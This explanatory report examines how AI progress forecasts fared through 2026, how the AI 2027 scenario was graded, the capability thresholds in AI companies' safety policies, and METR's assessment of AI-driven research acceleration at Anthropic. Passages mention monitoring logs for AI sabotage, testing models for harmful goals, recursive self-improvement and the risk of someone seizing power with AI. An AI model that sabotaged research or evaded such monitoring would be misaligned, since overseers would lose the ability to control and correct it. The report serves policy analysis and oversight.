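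The experts underestimated AI use at work because the survey gave them a starting figure that was too low. The median expert predicted that AI would assist with 4 percent of US working hours in 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7 percent. The survey had shown panellists a figure of 2 percent for 2024, which the researchers who produced it later raised to about 4.1 percent. The experts overestimated the growth, since they predicted that the share would double and on the revised figures it grew only about 1.4-fold.

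### Mathematics and longer-range forecasts

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about future milestones. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose those seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2025. OpenAI published an AI solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median estimate. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

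In 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, rising to 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Todd's estimate for 2027 was 7 percent, which he now calls "woefully off". A single proof can't refute a 10 percent forecast, since about one in ten events given that probability should happen. It is stronger evidence against the forecasts of the quarter of experts who gave 3 percent or less.

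The panellists' written reasons help to explain the low figures. One panellist, a mathematician, thought that AI could apply known techniques but could not do deeply creative work, and several others expected that a solution would require a new kind of AI. Some gave low figures partly because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. They thought this made the 2027 and 2030 deadlines almost impossible to meet, however good AI became.

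Panellists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem. Others dismissed such remarks as corporate publicity.

The median date for AGI in surveys of AI researchers also moved earlier, from 2061 in a study published in 2018 to 2047 in a 2023 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The paper leaves open whether researchers were responding to evidence or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years in the future. Only the 2047 date fits that habit, since it was 24 years away when researchers gave it. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert thought AGI had an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050, also 24 years away.

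The LEAP experts had changed their minds only a little over the previous nine months. Their average forecast for AI's effect on society in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture.

### The grading of AI 2027

Progress looks slower when compared with a more aggressive forecast. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Todd points out that the scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast.

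In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the AI 2027 scenario, which they had co-written, against what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They compared how fast each measurable quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario, and estimated that overall progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

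The scenario underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting about $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 when the real figure was about $20 billion. It greatly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real software bugs. The best score was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025 but rose only to 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

Grades also depend on how predictions are averaged and which version of a forecast is used. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65 percent by averaging over categories of prediction. Individual predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but they considered these a worse guide. They had also published a graph of time horizons that contained an error. Progress was at 66 percent of the predicted pace when measured against that graph, but 104 percent when measured against a typical run of the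 underlying model.

They calculated that at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the advance from fully automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The November 2026 revision

Nine months later, the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts had been too slow. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had run their model with each forecaster's own assumptions. Even in the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, the chance of a factor of 1.7 or more by November 2026 was less than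 4 percent.

On this measure, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged that AI's contribution to software research was behind the scenario's pace. Most of the measures they graded, such as test scores and revenue, are weak evidence of how much AI is helping its developers, which is the most important factor in their model.

Kokotajlo had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November 2026, all the forecasters thought one was likely to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at almost every task before 2028.

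They tried several simpler methods as well as their model:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in research taste in a straight line gave a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty about the inputs.
- Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can automate gave late 2027.
- Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.
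- Their full model, which also allows for further acceleration, gave February 2027 once they had filtered it to match the factor of 1.7.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these methods share much of their evidence, including recent data from Anthropic. The factor of 1.7 is also uncertain. It is close to 2^0.8, which is AI's contribution if AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling and the causes of acceleration multiply. METR would not have been surprised by an overall factor from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4 for that range. If AI's contribution were only 1.2, the old model would have had much less to explain.

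Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion. Until they find it, nobody can tell whether the revised forecast contains the same mistake. Their forecasts had been too fast in 2025 and too slow in the summer of 2026, so their record doesn't show whether the new dates are more likely to be too early or too late.

### Two ways to underestimate a trend

Todd attributes his early errors to two habits, and says his forecasts improved after he corrected both at the end of 2025. One was averaging an old trend with a new one. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

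In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Over 18 months, the old trend implied a rise of 9 points and the faster one a rise of 21. A forecaster who assumed a rate halfway between them would have predicted 15 points, which would have been 6 points too low, or about five months behind the faster trend.

Averaging the two trends was a reasonable response to uncertainty, but a planner who saw only the average would have prepared for an outcome that neither trend implied. If the trends were equally likely, a rise of 21 points had roughly an even chance, and a rise of 15 was less likely than either trend's figure. LEAP reduces this problem by asking panellists for high and low estimates on many questions.

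Todd's other mistake was to read scores in a straight line. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. A score can't keep doubling as it approaches 100, so a better rule for the whole range is that the odds of solving a problem, meaning successes divided by failures, grow by a constant factor. Suppose a model solves 2 percent of a test's problems and roughly 4 percent six months later. The two readings soon separate:

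| Time from start | Straight line (2 points every six months) | Odds double every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 2% |
| 1 year | 6% | 8% |
| 2 years | 10% | 25% |
| 3 years | 14% | 57% |
| 4 years | 18% | 84% |

A LEAP panellist forecasting results on several tests, including FrontierMath, described extending current trends in a straight line. The median expert's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro looks similar, rising by less than five points a year from 2026 to 2030.

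The odds rule can also mislead. Many tests contain faulty questions, so scores may level off below 100 percent, and scores sometimes rise faster or slower than the skill the test is meant to measure.

### Forecasts that were accurate or too optimistic

Some forecasters avoided these mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most worked or studied in AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. They were close on several tests:

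| Measure | Level at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after OpenAI's o3 model) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
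| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

So a capable group could predict test scores a year ahead without underestimating all of them. But these forecasters mostly came from the audience of a newsletter about AI progress, and a government choosing advisers in early 2025 would have had little reason to prefer them to the more eminent experts on the LEAP panel. Within the group, those who expected AGI after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it sooner.

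Forecasters have also overestimated progress on measures other than test scores. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, participants in an earlier tournament on the prediction site Metaculus underestimated test scores, as Steinhardt's forecasters did in 2022. But they overestimated growth in computing power and academic publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

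Most forecasters in Todd's comparison expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and they were right. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster explained his forecast for self-driving taxis by comparing AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. However well the taxis drive, they need permission from one city after another. Rising revenue shows customers find AI worth paying for, but revenue of $100 billion a year is still small compared with the world economy.

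Some company leaders were too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three of their predictions for 2025 that failed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90 percent of code, Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce. The site collects the most prominent predictions, so it probably makes leaders look worse than a full record would. Todd suggests assuming that anything a leader predicts within six months will take six to 18 months. A prediction of six months isn't very accurate if the result takes 18, but that one-year error is much smaller than the LEAP experts' errors of four or five years.

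High test scores can also overstate what AI can do at work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons. Designers often build tests to separate new models from old ones, not to compare models with people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train a model for a particular test. So Epoch AI gave models its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it sets for staff. In October 2026 the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

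*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including two newer ones. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capabilities index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

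This test covers only one small organisation's work, and Epoch AI sets its own standard. But it measures whether an employer could hand over a whole task and accept the result, which most of the forecasts left out. If a model does four-fifths of a task well, somebody still has to find and fix the rest. If the remaining fifth is quick to fix, AI will save a lot of labour long before it meets the standard.

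### From forecasting errors to danger

The long list of underestimates is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that improves at mathematics usually improves at programming and computer use as well, so one mistake about the general trend produces errors on many tests at once. Most of the results also come from a period of about two years, so they show that many respected forecasters missed one acceleration, not that forecasters always underestimate AI. Anyone who now adds a few years of extra progress to every forecast will overshoot if the trend slows.

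Forecasting tournaments need questions that somebody can settle by a fixed date, which favours test scores and revenue over the quality of a regulator or the reaction of a rival government. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI built them mainly by extending technical trends. Her example is Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He correctly expected chatbots to lead to models that reason in writing and then to agents, but most of his political and cultural predictions failed. Nardo thinks that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out, and that a good technical record is therefore becoming less useful.

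Underestimating AI progress matters more when the skills involved can do damage. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem decades before researchers expected, but the proof created no danger that hospitals or power companies had to prepare for. Of the tests in the survey of 421 people, respondents most underestimated progress on Cybench, which measures hacking. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and it did. The higher rating is only modest evidence that the danger itself arrived early, because a company's rating reflects caution as well as evidence, and the laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit from AI in completing the core tasks.

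The record is most useful for deciding how far ahead of a forecast date defences should be ready. Forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were off by four or five years, which suggests that a margin of a few months is too small wherever a similar error could leave a hospital or water network open to attack. These errors don't show how likely such an attack is or how much damage it would do.

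The survey also offers a little evidence about preparedness. Respondents had underestimated how quickly AI would learn to hack, but they expected public concern to grow faster than it did. They forecast that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6 percent did.

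## 2023 to 2026: company thresholds and the attempt to measure acceleration

Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to write rules that take effect when AI reaches a certain level of ability, whatever the date. Since 2023, leading AI companies have written similar rules for themselves. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next threshold.

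The companies designed these policies largely around misuse. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, its developer can filter the answers, restrict who uses the model and guard against theft. These safeguards keep a capability away from the wrong people, but they do little about the pace of AI research, where the users are the developer's own staff, whose job is to build better models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI research anyway, on the grounds that faster research could make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly.

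### The thresholds for AI research

Anthropic's policy page lists several changes to its threshold (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025 the company separated AI that could fully automate entry-level research from AI that could dramatically accelerate progress. In February 2026 it still thought Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the entry-level threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and more subjective.

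Anthropic rewrote the whole policy later that month. The new threshold referred to fitting two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. The rewrite also ended Anthropic's commitment to keep risk acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

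Under the version in force since July 2026, a model can meet the threshold if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. The other route is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate.
- The pace must be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
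- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security projects and keep logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of sabotage or theft. It also plans to test its models systematically for harmful goals, get better at finding ways around its own safeguards, and publish the findings for outside review. None of these measures requires it to slow down, although it says it remains free to pause.

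OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers AI self-improvement alongside biological, chemical and cyber threats. The framework has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it remained the foundation of the company's approach. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has comparable thresholds.

| Developer and level | Pace of progress | Ability of the AI | Consequence |
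|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Double the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Could replace all research scientists and engineers | Security projects, logging, tests for harmful goals, outside review |
| OpenAI, High | No separate test | As useful to every researcher as a very good mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Stronger security, and no release until safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI, Critical | A new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A superhuman research scientist | Safeguards during development, which must halt until OpenAI has specified them |
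| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than historical rates because of AI | Could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | Tighter security against theft of the model |

The same acceleration could therefore have different consequences at different companies. If AI tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic would be past its threshold and Google DeepMind probably would be too, but OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a fivefold acceleration. OpenAI is also the only one of the three that says development must halt. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company has never defined which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks before its release, but none tested it for self-improvement.

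### The meaning of "twice as fast"

To say that the pace of progress has doubled, an analyst needs a baseline, a measure and a way to identify the cause. The choice of baseline can change the result by more than a factor of two. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the trend was 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared and has been 14 since. If a developer's models now gained 21 points a year, progress would be 3.5 times as fast as in the first period and 1.5 times as fast as in the second. Anthropic's rule about the fastest earlier period would require the second comparison if the second period covered three generations of models.

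The measure needs a scale that makes clear what doubling means. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training and the efficiency of the algorithms each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years of normal progress happen in one, and effective compute grows 81-fold (9²). Growth of 18-fold, twice the normal figure, would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

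The cause is the hardest part to establish. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures of AI ability by fitting different curves to past results and checking how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. But people could have produced that acceleration by inventing a better training method, without much help from AI. Ideally, an analyst would compare Anthropic with an identical company whose researchers had no AI, but no such company exists. Anthropic asks only whether AI is a plausible cause, a low standard that suits an early warning better than a finding of fact.

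### METR's review of the February report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate.

Part of that evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. METR had found in earlier research that it is difficult to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR recommended a larger survey and other evidence that would reveal acceleration sooner.

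METR objected more broadly that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it. AI could make a company's researchers three times as fast while the company still needed all of them, so asking whether AI can replace staff would not reveal the speedup.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the original report. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The absence of such reports is reasonable evidence about a model people have used for three months, but it would not be available for a new model or for one that only Anthropic's staff can use. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on evidence outsiders could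 not see, such as its internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

### The August report and the factor of 1.97

By August, Anthropic's tests had become less useful. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Mythos 5 and a stronger, unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A better model cannot score much higher than one that already passes nearly every task, so the pace of progress became more important as evidence.

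*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than its AI models had caused the initial speed-up in 2025, but believed the models were a key reason the faster trend had continued.

METR also saw a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

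The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it would also have been true of a factor of 1.2, which is well below the threshold. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low.

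### METR's November assessment

The review accompanied a much larger investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

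Anthropic offered METR more access than METR had expected, but could refuse individual requests. The evaluators saw scores and training data for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, but did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves. They also learned when each model had become available to most employees. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor months before the public hears of the earlier model, or even if the public never gets to use it.

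Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based part of this on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
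| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, from all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions varies. METR said that most alternative assumptions fitted the data about as well as its own, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects how much the test scores can establish.

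METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or other developers might tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores a poorer guide to real ability. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow before late 2025, so a return to its usual pace could look like an acceleration.

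Data on unreleased models strengthened the case that the change was lasting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and otherwise no change in the trend, but the newer internal models don't fit that reading. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) By his account, Anthropic's own published estimates that autumn had been at least 1.5 and then about 1.7.

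Scripps News (2026), in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, summarised METR's result as AI systems developing around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This omits that the result applies to well-specified tasks, which have answers that somebody can check. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far the finding applies to more complicated work.

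### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher told it that hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80 percent. Another researcher said that writing the code to test an idea used to take a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone, but with AI's help they were trying far more ideas.

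The 80 percent figure is a subjective judgement, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the share. Anthropic removed much of METR's reasoning on this point before publication, so readers have little way to tell whether 50 or 95 percent would have been as reasonable.

AI's share of the increase also affects whether Anthropic met its own threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that it already had. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the full version. Yet Anthropic has to compare its pace with the pace it would expect without AI, as well as with its past pace. If progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old one. The actual pace would then be about 1.7 times the pace without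 AI (2 ÷ 1.2), short of double. With the same 80 percent share, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before to reach double the pace without AI. METR's range includes that figure, but its central estimate is lower.

Cotra also calculated how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled overall progress. Anthropic's example of a normal year, in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, illustrates her method. Doubling progress would mean 81-fold growth in effective compute instead of ninefold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal improvement in one year. Cotra allowed for a rate two to three times normal.

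If labour and chips matter equally in research, the rate of improvement rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to double or triple it. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra thought the necessary speed-up might by now be about tenfold. She noted that this was close to Anthropic staff's estimate of 12.

The match is less impressive than it looks. The figure of 12 comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The calculation also depends heavily on chips' share of research effort. If that share is two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, researchers would have to work eight to 27 times as fast even if ideas did not become harder to find.

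In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge to calculate that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. The calculation holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely state its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but it could not describe the redacted material. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic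 removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which a reader would need to judge that finding.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is hard to dismiss, because publishing a method for speeding up research could cause the acceleration that METR was trying to measure. Withholding such a method also protects a company from its competitors. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Full publication would not have settled everything, since METR said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

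### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and had to tell investors about its risks. Zinner compared three versions of the company's securities filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, citing its overall pace and "what we expect from future models". It said the decision did not rest on what it had observed from current models.

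A day before the last version, Anthropic said with some uncertainty, in a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy allows Anthropic to act on either observed or expected progress.

A good reason to count expected progress is that researchers can calculate a trend only after several models have appeared, and by then the work that produced the acceleration is over. METR needed about a year of scores to estimate that the pace had roughly doubled since October 2025. If the pace had been doubled for that whole year, Anthropic would by then have made an extra year of progress at the old rate. Acting on a forecast can avoid this delay, but forecasts of AI progress have often been wrong. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's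 forecast because the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

It is also unclear what the announcement changed. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. It had begun its ambitious security projects by April, well before it declared the threshold met.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often the company's AI agents completed research tasks from staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate was 46 percent in October, compared with 23 percent in March. Success varied from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for customers. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days.

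These figures do not show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. Suppose tasks of this length fill half of a researcher's time, and AI completes 46 percent of them without the researcher spending any time on supervision. That frees 23 percent of the researcher's time, enough to do about 1.3 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.77). The effect on AI progress would be smaller, because experiments also need chips. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. It would rise if they learned to avoid tasks that AI does badly, even if AI had not improved, and it could fall while AI got better if they handed over harder tasks.

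Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant acceleration, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

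A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that *The News International* reported on 29 November. He may have been using the term loosely, the lab may have changed its view, or both statements could be true. If ideas are becoming harder to find, AI might be contributing a great deal just to keep progress at its old rate. For example, if the pace without AI would have fallen to 0.7 times its earlier level, progress with AI would be about 1.4 times as fast as without it, even though the index rose as steadily as before.

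A company in that position would not meet a threshold based on acceleration from historical rates, even though it depended heavily on AI. Readers therefore can't use the three companies' results to rank them by how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's main figure compares the present with the past, OpenAI's gives the success rate on tasks its staff selected, and Google DeepMind's describes the trend in its own index.

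### From pace to risk

Planners can infer from a measured acceleration that a capability is likely to arrive sooner, but this does not establish whether hospitals will be more exposed to attack, because the same AI may also help defenders prepare faster.

The index that METR used also does not show which abilities are improving. Two models could gain the same number of points, one mostly in mathematics and the other mostly in hacking, with very different consequences for hospitals. A developer could pose a serious risk without accelerating, for instance by releasing an already dangerous model with weak safeguards.

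METR found both that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its acceleration threshold by July and that the risk from its models was low. These findings are consistent because the threshold works as an early warning, which would be of little use if it took effect only once the danger was high. Somebody still has to estimate the danger separately, as Anthropic and METR did.

A measure of pace can directly show how quickly a safety assessment goes out of date. Anthropic's 2026 risk reports came out in February and August. If the pace of progress has doubled, the six months between them contain a year's progress at the old rate. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it covered. At twice the old pace, that delay would equal more than seven months of earlier progress.

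## 2024 to 2026: from predicting the date to preparing for early arrival

Forecasters have missed some AI milestones by four or five years, and developers can confirm that progress has sped up only after it has happened. Governments therefore have to decide how much to prepare while the evidence is incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may commit a government to measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

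Rules set early can miss later ways of improving AI models. Some governments decide how closely to regulate a model by how much computing power was used to train it. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer, which a training threshold does not count. Waiting is also a problem because assessments go out of date. In February 2026, using evidence published before December, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR had tested a model that could complete tasks that take a person about three hours, with 80 percent success.

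Better evidence would not remove every obstacle. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI companies do not bear all the harm their models cause, and that a company that tests for longer may lose customers to a less careful rival. Those incentives would remain even if everybody agreed on the risk.

### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate what this would demand of institutions, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In that timeline, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

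Faster technological progress would change more than the dates, because people cannot think, learn or negotiate ten times as fast and many institutions follow fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They also cite the Covid pandemic, when US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

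The thought experiment helps planners see which parts of the building time (B in the earlier timeline) AI is likely to shorten, though it is not evidence that AI will cause such an acceleration. AI may write a software fix in minutes, but a hospital still has to test it, find a time to shut down its equipment and train its staff.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also answer the objection that people could leave most other problems to AI if AI far more capable than people is on its way and people can keep it under control. They accept this for some problems. Hiring more people to search for new drugs by hand, for example, makes little sense if AI will soon search much faster. In their view, a problem can wait if suitable AI will arrive before the problem does and no opportunity to deal with it will disappear in the meantime.

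Attempts to seize power fail the first condition. Somebody could use moderately capable AI to take over a country before better AI was available to help stop them, and might then control the better AI too. Opportunities can disappear for several reasons:

- **Time lags:** treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn about a subject before they have to make decisions about it.
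- **Precedents:** early rules can last a long time. The last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
- **Uncertainty about who will win:** two rival states might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power to a 20 percent chance of having all of it. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

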